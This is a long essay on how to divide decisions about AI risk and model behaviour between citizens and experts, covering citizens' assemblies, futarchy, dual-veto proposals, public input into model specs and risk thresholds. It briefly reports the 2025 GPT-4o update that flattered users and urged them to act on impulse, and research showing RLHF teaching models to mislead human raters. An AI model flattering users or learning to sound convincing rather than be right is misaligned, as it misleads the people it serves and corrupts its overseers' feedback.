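Participants also changed their minds about some empirical claims in the 2023 surveys. In Spain and the US, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 percentage points. That claim is well established, so those people learned something true. But agreement that chatbots will make people less lonely rose by about 11 points in Spain, and agreement that they will make students lose the ability to think critically fell in all four countries, by as much as 7 points in Brazil. Researchers hadn't settled either question in 2023, and participants had no good way to do so in a weekend. It is a little uncomfortable that both shifts favored the product of the company that organized the event.

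The same problem would be much more serious for catastrophic risk. In the forecasting tournament, domain experts ended at a 3% chance of extinction from AI and superforecasters at 0.38%. A lay panel that heard both sides for three weekends would understand the dispute better than most people do, but if it voted for 3%, the vote would mostly reflect which speakers had been more convincing.

Some people want mini-publics to take on questions that depend on this dispute. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of AI companies and governments. They argue that companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. Outside evaluators can check what a company is doing, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators that the company brought in and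 that apply the company's own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a witness that all parties find credible.

Such an assembly might be credible because nobody in the race had picked its members, but that wouldn't help it estimate the danger. It could avoid choosing between the specialists by answering conditional questions, such as how long a delay it would accept if the chance of extinction were 0.4%, and how long if it were 3%. If members wanted the same delay in both cases, the specialists' disagreement wouldn't matter for that decision. If members wanted a much longer delay at 3%, governments would know that research to narrow the specialists' disagreement was worth funding.

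## Ways to divide decisions between public and experts

Even if a citizens' assembly says how long a delay it would accept at each level of risk, someone still has to combine its answers with an estimate of the risk, and someone has to make the final decision. Some people who have proposed ways to arrange this feared that frightened voters would misdirect regulators, others that experts would answer to nobody, and others that governments would ignore what people already know.

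### An expert agency under political oversight

In *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the judge Stephen Breyer (1995) wanted to give experts more control because he thought public fear directed protection at the wrong hazards. In his account, people misjudge health risks, Congress reacts to their alarm, and regulators have to work with uncertain science. The government then spends huge sums to prevent a few deaths from one hazard while doing little about others. Regulators can even add to the danger. Breyer cites sewage rules that were meant to save one life every five years but would have caused two extra cancer deaths every year by encouraging people to burn the waste.

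His remedy was an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to build a coherent system across many risk programs. Elected politicians would still write its mandate and could change the law if they disliked the results.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who under President Obama ran the White House office that reviews regulations, similarly argues that when people can vividly imagine an outcome, they pay too little attention to how likely it is. He cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If people react to AI catastrophes in this way, someone who tells a pollster she would accept a 1% risk might have given the same answer about a 2% risk.

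Critics reply that apparently misplaced fear may be a considered preference. A woman who wants more money spent on preventing deaths from nuclear accidents than on preventing the same number from car crashes may object to risks that other people impose on her. An agency that counts only deaths overrules that preference. Sunstein answers that governments should respect people's values but not their factual mistakes, so a legislature could tell the agency to give involuntary risks extra weight. That works if someone can reliably tell values from mistakes, but the agency would be the one deciding, and it would be tempted to class any inconvenient demand as a mistake.

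Stephen F. Williams praises much of the diagnosis in Breyer's book, but his review repeats a remark that Breyer would hand most problems to "a room full of people as smart as he is". He also criticizes Breyer for almost completely neglecting interest groups. If lobbying causes many of the bad rules, a powerful agency makes lobbying easier by giving lobbyists a single target. This could be a serious problem in AI, because many of the people who understand the newest models work for the companies that sell them.

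### Citizens choose the aims and experts the means

The philosopher Thomas Christiano (2015), in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*, proposes that citizens choose society's aims and experts work out how to achieve them. Citizens would also limit how society may pursue those aims, and decide what to give up when two aims conflict. Their choices have to be definite enough to guide policy. "Make AI safe and useful" would be too vague, but policymakers could act on "accept up to a 1% chance of this harm in return for that benefit".

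Christiano argues that people in modern societies disagree too deeply to share a public standard for identifying who is wiser about values. Officially giving some people extra power would therefore mean publicly favoring their interests. He doesn't claim that everyone is equally wise, and any citizen may decide to follow someone she thinks is wiser. Citizens can also choose aims and still have enough time for their jobs and families, which they wouldn't have if they had to master toxicology.

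Christiano originally thought it was enough for experts to pursue citizens' aims, even if citizens had no way of knowing that they did. Snježana Prijić-Samaržija (2015), in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*, objects that deferring to experts in this way requires blind trust. She persuaded Christiano, who now thinks citizens need both reasonable confidence that experts are serving their aims and a way to respond when they lose that confidence.

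They can get that confidence, he argues, from four safeguards that he had already proposed for keeping experts honest:

- Solidarity. Citizens can rely more safely on experts who share their background and aims.
- Overlapping understanding. A biologist who knows some machine learning can catch some of a machine learning researcher's mistakes.
- Competition. Experts with different politics look for evidence that their rivals left out.
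- Sanctions. Experts who turn out to be careless or dishonest lose influence or their posts.

If the checks on how political parties use science work, Christiano expects "alarm bells" to go off when a party relies on science that falls well below the standards of its field. Citizens can notice the alarm without following the science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they already take shortcuts of this kind when they learn about politics from unions, newspapers and friends.

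In *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, Christiano (2019) gives some evidence that people who do badly on political knowledge tests can still use their votes well. When southern US states took the vote away from Black citizens after Reconstruction, Black people and poor whites lost a large share of their public funding, including money for schools. They got much of it back soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. But Christiano acknowledges that richer and better-educated people know more about politics and that politicians listen to them more. He would reduce the gap partly by giving workers more say in running their companies, since people learn a lot about politics at work.

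Parents in the South could see whether their children's schools had improved, but nobody can see whether a developer has kept the chance of a catastrophe at 1% instead of 2%. Citizens would therefore depend almost entirely on others to warn them, which only works if outsiders can examine the model. SecureBio caught the problem with GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals only because it had access before release. A developer that picks its own testers, or has none, can keep citizens from hearing about such problems.

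### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposes a form of government he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. The measure might start from national income and add things like health, leisure and the environment. People betting in markets would then determine which policies the government adopts to raise measured welfare.

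In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues against simply putting experts in charge, because they might serve their own interests and would soon no longer be the people who know most. In a betting market, anyone who can tell that the current price is wrong can make money by correcting it, while people who overrate their knowledge lose money and eventually stop betting. He cites a fairly good record for these markets, which beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections and beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight.

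For each proposed policy, people would trade an asset that pays out in proportion to measured welfare. There would be two markets. In one, the organizers cancel every trade if the government doesn't adopt the policy, and in the other they cancel every trade if it does. The two prices then estimate welfare with the policy and without it. If *W* is welfare, *N* means adopting the new policy and *Q* means keeping the status quo, the policy becomes law when

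$$E[W \mid N] > E[W \mid Q]$$

and the difference is clear. As an example of a cautious standard, Hanson suggests requiring a price difference of at least twice the usual gap between buyers' and sellers' offers, in each of two consecutive weeks.

In a thin market, meaning one with few traders, a single trade can move the price a long way. One reason markets are thin, according to *Issues In Information Market Design*, is that people can lose money if news makes their offer a bad one before anyone responds, so they prefer assets where they expect a quick response. A market on one unreleased AI model could easily attract almost no traders.

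Hanson replies that a market can't stay thin if it decides something important. A company that tried to buy approval by pushing up the price would offer easy profits to anyone who traded against it. He concedes that if other traders think a manipulator may know something they don't, they will let him move the price, though he expects such errors to cancel out on average. An AI developer would be a difficult case because it knows far more about its model than anyone else and badly wants approval. Traders could guess which way it was pushing the price but would find it hard to tell how much of the push came from real knowledge.

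A prediction market can also mislead regulators who treat it only as advice. Suppose regulators have secret test results and release only the models that did well on the tests. Traders will expect released models to turn out fine, so the price for "release" will be high even for a model that looks worrying from outside. Hanson proposes having the insiders trade too, or letting the market make the decision.

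Bets on extinction are a harder problem because nobody would be left to collect. Suppose welfare will be 100 without a new AI system and 120 with it, unless the system kills everyone, which has a 2% chance. A trader who only wants to make money should value the asset at 120, because he can't collect anything if everyone dies. The system therefore scores 120 against 100, and would score the same if the chance of extinction were 50%.

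Hanson suggests including in the welfare measure an official estimate of the disasters that the country has risked but escaped. If officials conclude afterwards that the chance of disaster was *q*, and *D* is the value that voters' representatives put on the disaster, the adjusted measure is

$$W' = (1-q)W + qD$$

With *q* at 2% and *D* at 0, the result is 117.6, so the system is still the better choice. Lowering *D* to −1,000 reduces the result to 97.6, which makes the system the worse choice. The representatives would therefore have to decide how bad extinction is, which seems right, since that is a value question.

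But traders would be betting on what the officials will say about *q*. Decades of survival would give the officials almost no evidence about whether the danger had been 3% or 0.38%, so the result would depend heavily on who appointed them. For extinction, futarchy would therefore mostly revert to control by experts.

### Analysis and deliberation in repeated rounds

Ortwin Renn, a German sociologist who studies risk, proposes that experts and the public take turns, much as the National Academies recommended in 1996. In the procedure he developed with colleagues, interest groups first list what matters to them, such as health, cost and fairness. Experts then estimate how each option would affect each of these concerns. Finally, a panel of randomly chosen citizens weighs the results and recommends an option. If the citizens find a gap, the experts can fill it.

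The argument for letting citizens and experts question each other before a vote is that neither group knows at the start which facts will matter. Suppose experts report that a model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and citizens ask where the danger comes from. The experts check and find that most of the risk comes from one feature that few people use. An earlier vote on the 2% figure would only have recorded a disagreement that this exchange could resolve.

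But taking turns is slow. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so a panel that spent a year on the first would have finished long after the company had replaced it. People who could have benefited from the model would have waited that whole year. Long processes also favor organizations with paid staff over volunteers who have to take time off work.

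Renn recommends matching the amount of consultation to the dispute. Officials can handle a well-understood risk routinely. Experts should confer when the evidence is complicated, affected groups should join when much is uncertain, and the wider public should take part when people disagree about values. An AI regulator could follow this advice by holding long consultations on general rules, then quickly checking each new model against them.

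The rules would soon need revising, though. Between April and December 2026, the best models in the AI Security Institute's tests went from sometimes breaking into a small, weakly defended network to breaking into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. A consultation that began in the spring could have produced sensible rules for models that were already outdated. It would help to agree in advance on which test results would reopen the discussion.

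### Requiring both groups to agree

In October 2025, AI researchers and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence that neither scientists nor the public could lift alone (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized, describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Lifting the ban would take both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will keep the technology safe and under control and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

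The institute also released a US poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but someone can want regulation and still want American companies to get there first. The 64% figure suggests that most Americans would give scientists a veto.

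Neither condition can replace the other, because scientists have no authority to consent on everyone's behalf and public enthusiasm wouldn't make a dangerous system controllable.

A second veto can also catch mistakes. Suppose that scientists and the public each wrongly approve 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly reject 20% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. If both have to approve, only 4% of dangerous systems get through, but 36% of safe ones fail. Compared with one group deciding alone, the share of dangerous systems approved falls by 16 percentage points and the share of safe systems rejected rises by 16. Let *p* again be the probability that a system is dangerous, *C*<sub>1</sub> the cost of a false alarm and *C*<sub>2</sub> the cost of a miss. The second veto then lowers the expected cost if

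$$0.16\,p\,C_2 > 0.16\,(1-p)\,C_1$$

If *p* is 2%, a miss has to be more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably think losing control of a superintelligence is far worse than that, but few would think so about a faulty chatbot update. The benefit also depends on the public judging independently, because if it adopted the scientists' view, its veto would catch none of the dangers they missed.

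Many people object that two vetoes would block all change. If "broad consensus" means that 90% of scientists agree, slightly more than 10% can block a system forever. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz signed the statement and collected reactions to it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, didn't see how existing research could continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe". He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever.

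Tegmark replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball answered that restrictions on child labor are far easier to implement. Ball's point seems right, and it matters more for a rule with two conditions than for a simple ban, because somebody has to certify that each condition has been met. Stuart Russell, who also signed, described the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level.

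But scientists can't determine an acceptable level of risk by themselves. If the public doesn't set one first, scientists who agree completely about the danger could still disagree about whether the system is "safe", and that difference in values would keep the ban in place. A numerical limit would remove that source of deadlock. The ban would still favor leaving superintelligence unbuilt, as the signers intended. They could add that the current situation isn't neutral either, because it lets a few companies take the risk for everyone.

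### The same model under each arrangement

Suppose experts put the chance that releasing a model will cause a serious harm at 2%. Most of the public would accept no more than 1%, and the benefit is large. Count the benefit as 1 if all goes well, and the harm as a loss of *H*. The expected value of releasing the model is

$$V = (1-p) - pH$$

which is zero when *p* is 1/(1 + *H*). So a limit of 1%, if it comes from weighing the harm against this benefit, puts *H* at 99, and releasing at 2% makes sense only if *H* is below 49.

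| Arrangement | Decision at 2% | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert agency | Release, if the agency puts *H* below 49 | A law that sets the limit at 1% |
| Citizens choose aims | Stop, while experts look for a way to reach 1% | Citizens raise their limit |
| Betting markets | Depends on the welfare measure and the traders | A different value for the harm, or new evidence about its likelihood |
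| Repeated rounds | No decision until both groups know more | Answers to the questions each group raises |
| Both must agree | Stop | Public acceptance, and agreement among scientists that the model is safe |

Under futarchy, the release goes ahead if the welfare measure sets *H* at 20, which makes *V* 0.58, but not if it sets *H* at 99, which makes *V* −1. If traders disagree with the experts and think the chance of harm is only 0.5%, *V* is 0.5 even when *H* is 99, and the release goes ahead although the experts' estimate is above the public's limit. If the harm is extinction and the measure doesn't include it, the market price doesn't reflect the danger at all.

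People following Renn's procedure would ask who would be harmed, whether the experts could make the model safer, and whether the public had the benefit in mind when it chose 1%. Someone who heard only about the danger may have chosen a low number because she saw no reason to accept any risk. The procedure doesn't settle whether to keep the model off the market in the meantime.

Suppose the experts find that switching off a few features would keep 90% of the benefit and cut the chance of harm to 0.8%. If *H*, the severity of the harm, is 20, the restricted model is worth about 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the full one. If *H* is 99, the restricted model is worth about 0.10, which is still better than holding the model back. The agency and the public would both prefer the restricted model, even though they disagree about how bad the harm is. Where both groups have to agree, scientists would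 still have to accept 0.8% as safe. Anthropic chose this kind of option when it launched Fable 5 with biology blocked, but a poll limited to releasing the model or holding it back would not have included it.

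## Using public input to decide how models behave

Besides making a one-time decision about whether to release a model, a developer has to decide how the model should answer people who feel dizzy, lonely, or unsure how to vote. Laypeople already influence these answers by rating them during training and reacting to them as users, and a few take part in studies that inform the model specification.

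### Ratings, reactions and rules

Ratings affect model behavior most directly. Paid raters compare answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers the reward model scores highly. Sodhi, Li and colleagues note in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026) that reward models learn from millions of these judgments and can pick up unintended biases from them. One such bias is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

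Developers learn how users react through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and through A/B tests, which give a small share of users a new version and compare their responses with those of other users. Reactions can also reveal faults that nobody tested for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to read users' responses, detect when a chatbot has done something wrong, and work out what it was. Users only have to notice that an answer was bad, which they can often do without knowing why.

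Raters and users don't have to think about what the general rule should be. Studies for the model specification are meant to find that out, but each involves only about a thousand people.

### Rules from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The two organizations sought a roughly representative sample by age, gender, income and geography (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own.

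Polis sorts people into groups by how they vote, and here it found two. The researchers favored statements that both groups supported, using a score that is roughly the share of one group that agrees multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose group A has 80% of the participants and group B has 20%. A statement backed by 90% of A and 20% of B has 76% support overall but scores only 0.18. A statement backed by 60% of each group scores 0.36, so it ranks higher despite having fewer supporters.

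In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues trained one model on the public's rules and another on rules written at Anthropic. The two sets shared about half their ideas, but the public's rules put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively where the other model might refuse.

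A thousand laypeople can produce rules that work in training, but choosing rules by consensus leaves out the questions that divide people most. Some participants wanted the AI to put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, others wanted the reverse, and neither rule made it into the final set. A model still has to answer questions where liberty and welfare conflict, so the people who train it decide how.

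### What OpenAI's participants wanted

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that the company used pilots with about 1,000 people to inform some changes to the spec. In its later collective alignment study, published in August 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They weren't asked to write rules. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

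The 80% is hard to interpret. Developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so it could agree with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec. OpenAI also chose the requests, and a different selection could have given a different figure.

To turn the disagreements into rules, OpenAI tried having either a reasoning model or a researcher propose changes. The researcher noticed from one conversation that participants would want a chatbot to pick up on indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. Staff then reviewed the proposals and were less likely to accept changes to the rules that users can't override. They never showed participants the final wording.

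OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's results, lists the main decisions. OpenAI clarified that its model may write political content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns, provided it doesn't exploit people's characteristics to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many wanted erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed it pending more research and better safeguards.

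These are reasonable grounds for refusing, given what the participants judged. They ranked individual answers, and a single tailored leaflet does little harm. The danger comes from sending a different leaflet to each of ten million voters, and nobody asked the participants about that. They also judged erotica without weighing child safety or the chance that users would become emotionally dependent.

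In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used data from the same study to examine why people preferred certain answers. For each request, participants had rated ready-made criteria, such as warning a manager about the legal risks of refusing to hire women, from −10 to 10. They could also write and rate their own. The cleaned data contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to score new answers, then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank the answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the crowd's average preferences fairly well but individual preferences poorly.

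Developers still write the rules. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, but staff from several departments approve the final text, and public feedback is one of several inputs. The company acknowledges that intelligence alone can't determine which trade-offs to make between values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that when OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values in October 2026, it said that it writes the document and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) likewise describes the constitution as the company's own vision for Claude.

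So the public mostly supplies evidence. When OpenAI published reasons for its refusals in 2025, it came close to treating participants as advisers who are owed a reply, but it hadn't promised them one. A US law that dictated the contents of these documents might not survive in court. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that such regulation runs into the First Amendment. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers also have little independent advice to follow.

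### When people like the wrong answer

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it became much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

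The Model Spec already discouraged this behavior. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it had an entire section on the subject. A good rule was not enough when the ratings used in training rewarded the model for breaking it.

The testers hadn't diagnosed the problem either, since some of them were more concerned about tone and style. Ordinary users helped expose it. OpenAI monitored their feedback for two days after the launch, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about one answer, but users take longer to notice that the chatbot calls all their business ideas brilliant.

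It is tempting to conclude that approval measures what people like, and measures truth only where they can check it. A simple model shows why that might be so. Suppose a rater can check an answer with probability *c*, and then approves it only if it is right. Otherwise she approves it with probability *s*, which depends on how convincing it sounds. If a share *q* of the answers are right, her approval rate is

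$$A = cq + (1-c)s$$

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a rater can check one answer in five. She approves the checked answers that are right and half of the answers she can't check, so she approves 52% overall. Making the model right 80% of the time would raise her approval to 56%. Making it sound more convincing, so that she approves 70% of the answers she can't check, would raise it to 68%. If both improvements are equally easy, training that maximizes approval will mostly make the model more convincing.

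In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Training on human feedback didn't make the model better at either task, but after training, people mistook its wrong answers for right ones more often, by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. These people could have checked the answers with enough time, so being able to check an answer in principle isn't enough to make someone's judgment of it reliable.

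The solution is to make checking easier. Developers can give raters more time and sources, mix in questions with known answers, and send specialist answers to specialists. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who smells gas in the kitchen. It marks as wrong an answer that tells him to open the windows, unplug the stove and run to a neighbor. A rater might well prefer that answer because it is so definite, but a gas engineer would know that unplugging an appliance can make a spark.

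The flattery episode also suggests that approval measures only what people like in the moment, one answer at a time. The October 2026 Spec includes guidance meant to account for this. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against optimizing for "immediate approval" and against deciding privately what someone really wants. Instead, the model should raise things the user may have overlooked and leave the choice to them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

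### Four behaviors, taken apart

Ratings and surveys are more useful when a developer knows which part of a behavior they are evidence about.

| Behavior | Value part | Empirical part | Best placed on the empirical part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | Whether a chatbot should try to influence politics | Whether its claims are true, and whether it describes each side accurately | Specialists in the policy, and supporters of each side |
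| Emotional companionship | What adults may choose, and how much dependence is too much | Whether it relieves loneliness or causes dependence | Psychologists, users and their families |
| Medical advice | How to weigh a missed illness against a false alarm | What is probably wrong, and what happens to people who follow the advice | Doctors, and patients who have since had a diagnosis |
| Help with dangerous biology | How much useful help to give up for more safety | Whether an answer brings someone closer to a weapon | Specialists in virology and biosecurity |

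A developer could ask supporters of each party to rate how well a political answer describes their own party's position. It should then judge the answer by the lower rating, because with an average, pleasing the larger party could make up for caricaturing the smaller one. Supporters' ratings should count for less on matters of fact. Participants in OpenAI's study wanted an answer about universal basic income to give arguments on both sides and cite real trials. Economists should say what those trials found, even if the result disappoints one side.

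Researchers can measure how much more persuasive a political message becomes when it is tailored to its recipient. A survey can find out whether people mind a campaign saying different things to different voters, but it should ask about the whole campaign instead of a single message. For now, OpenAI forbids campaigns from using its products to produce individualized messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one first.

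OpenAI came close to treating companionship as purely a question of values. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT by saying that the company wasn't the world's "moral police" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Many participants in the August study would have agreed with him.

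But the plan depended on facts that neither Altman nor the participants knew. All eight members of OpenAI's council on well-being reportedly warned that users could become emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access the feature, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At one point the company's age check mistook about 12% of underage users for adults, which would have given them access. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) adds that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and that some investors saw little to gain. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely and said it would study the long-term effects first.

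Lay opinion on what adults may do in private was still worth having, and the council had no special authority on that question. But people who have become dependent on a chatbot may be among the last to realize it, so their high ratings are weak evidence that it is good for them. To find out whether it is, psychologists would have to follow users for months, compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot, and see how users fare after they stop. Users can then say how much dependence they would accept in return for feeling less lonely.

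Under the October 2025 Spec, the model answers medical questions with information but not the definitive advice that a licensed professional should give. One of the Spec's examples is a user who gets dizzy on standing up. She can't tell whether the answer omits the one symptom that should worry her, and she may well prefer a confident "drink more water" to a list of possible causes. Doctors should therefore score the accuracy of medical answers, preferably against real patients' eventual diagnoses. Patients are good judges of whether they understood an answer. If a developer asks them to rate the answer again a month later, some will have a diagnosis, and their ratings will be better evidence of whether the advice was right.

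The chatbot also has to decide when to send someone to the emergency room. If missing an emergency is 200 times as bad as a needless trip, it should send anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above about 0.5%. Doctors can estimate that chance. Patients should have most of the say over how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip, but not all of it, because needless trips make other people wait longer.

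Lay ratings are worst suited to questions about dangerous biology. A layperson can't tell a harmless explanation from one that supplies a missing step in building a weapon, and may reward a thorough answer for details that a biosecurity specialist wants removed. When a question falls near the edge of the ban on helping to build biological weapons, specialists have to judge how much an answer would help an attacker. Laboratory researchers, who lose most when a filter blocks too much, can say which blocked questions matter for their work. The public can then say how many students and researchers it is willing to turn away for a given reduction in danger.

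Some refusals to help with weapons don't depend on technical knowledge. The October 2025 Spec allows the model to calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one meter, but not if the user says he wants to build the bomb. The formula is in any school geometry book, so refusing barely hinders him. OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse what he is doing. A chemist is no better qualified than anyone else to judge whether a chatbot should avoid giving that endorsement. But refusing to answer a question about growing a virus may withhold something the user couldn't find elsewhere, and only a virologist can judge whether it does.

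### Which public, and who gets outvoted

The 2023 rules came only from Americans. OpenAI's 2025 participants lived in 19 countries, but about a third were in the US and all had to be able to read English. People almost everywhere use these models. Even a perfect sample of the world would not settle whether one average should apply to everybody.

Whether a model behaves differently in different countries can reasonably depend on where the effects fall. How warmly a chatbot talks mostly affects the person using it, so countries can have different defaults, and OpenAI has said that it may develop several. An engineered virus would cross borders, so a loose biology filter in one country puts people in all the others at risk, and countries need a common rule. That rule can't give every country a veto, because the most cautious one would then decide for the rest. Still, a country that wants a stricter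 filter has a stronger complaint than one that dislikes the chatbot's tone.

Local defaults can also harm people who live there. Suppose most people in a country want the chatbot to recommend "conversion therapy", which is supposed to change people's sexual orientation. Major medical bodies have found that it lacks scientific validity and is linked to depression and suicidal thoughts, and a local majority vote can't change that for a gay teenager. The October 2025 Spec gives him some protection, because local versions of ChatGPT may change only the lowest level of rules unless the law requires further changes.

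Averaging public input can hide the views of the people an answer is about. One request in the CoVal data asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One participant wanted the answer to point out patriarchal power dynamics and drawbacks for women. The condensed version of the data keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, and here they only require the answer to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. About 17 people responded to each request, so probably none of them was a woman in a polygynous marriage in rural Senegal.

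The scoring rule for the full data has a similar effect. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as one that a single person rated equally highly. Participants never saw the criteria that others had written, so an idea that only one person thought of always got the lowest weight, even if all the others would have agreed with it. Showing the new criteria to a second group of participants would fix this.

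Multiplying support across groups, as Polis does, protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough for the software to detect them as a group. People who have survived a suicide attempt are few and have varied opinions, but they know things about a chatbot's replies to suicidal users that most participants don't. A developer should recruit them separately, report their answers separately, and explain its decision when it goes against them. They shouldn't get a veto, since they will disagree among themselves and other people's privacy is also at stake. Majorities sometimes look after minorities, as in 2023, when Americans wanted a rule on accessibility.

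### When the evidence is dangerous

A developer can usually answer doubts about its experts by publishing the evidence they saw. But publishing the biology questions that a model should refuse, along with its best answers, would help an attacker learn how to cause harm. The public therefore has to accept a filter without seeing the reasons for it.

People can decide how to weigh blocking legitimate questions against answering dangerous ones before anyone looks at the secret material. A survey could ask whether they would block a topic if doing so turned away 1,000 legitimate questions for every dangerous one, and whether they would still block it at 100,000. Specialists would then apply the answers to the secret evidence. Specialists the developer didn't choose should repeat the assessment, because a developer that wants a popular product may be tempted to undercount dangerous questions.

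A few laypeople with security clearance could also sit in. They could check that the specialists had used the public's ratio instead of their own and had declared any ties to the company, though they couldn't check the virology. British courts similarly use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who represent people excluded from closed hearings.

Much of the rest is safe to publish, including how many questions the filter blocks, how many of those are harmless, and who reviewed the filter. A company may also want to keep a result secret because it is embarrassing, so someone outside the company should decide which parts are too dangerous to release.

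## Deciding how much AI risk is acceptable

A company that loosens a biology filter accepts some extra danger, even if nobody writes down how much. Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to set the limit before they know how risky a model is, because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to call the model's risk acceptable, however high it is. But nobody can apply a 1% limit without knowing what it is 1% of, over how many years, and what happens to a model that exceeds it.

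### Six steps to a limit

Koessler and colleagues found no good general guidance on setting risk thresholds, so they compared practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power, shipping and space launches. They ask first which type of risk a limit should cover, and then how much of that risk to accept. Applying the limit to a model also takes an estimate of the risk, a capability that developers can test for, and a planned response. Counting the unit and period separately, that makes six steps, and technical specialists have a special claim to only two of them, the estimate and the choice of capability:

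| Step | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms | Deaths from engineered viruses, but not lost jobs | Value |
| Choose the unit and period | Added risk per year, worldwide | Mixed |
| Set the tolerable level | A 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an epidemic | Value, informed by facts about benefits and costs |
| Estimate the risk | A 1-in-50,000 chance per year | Empirical |
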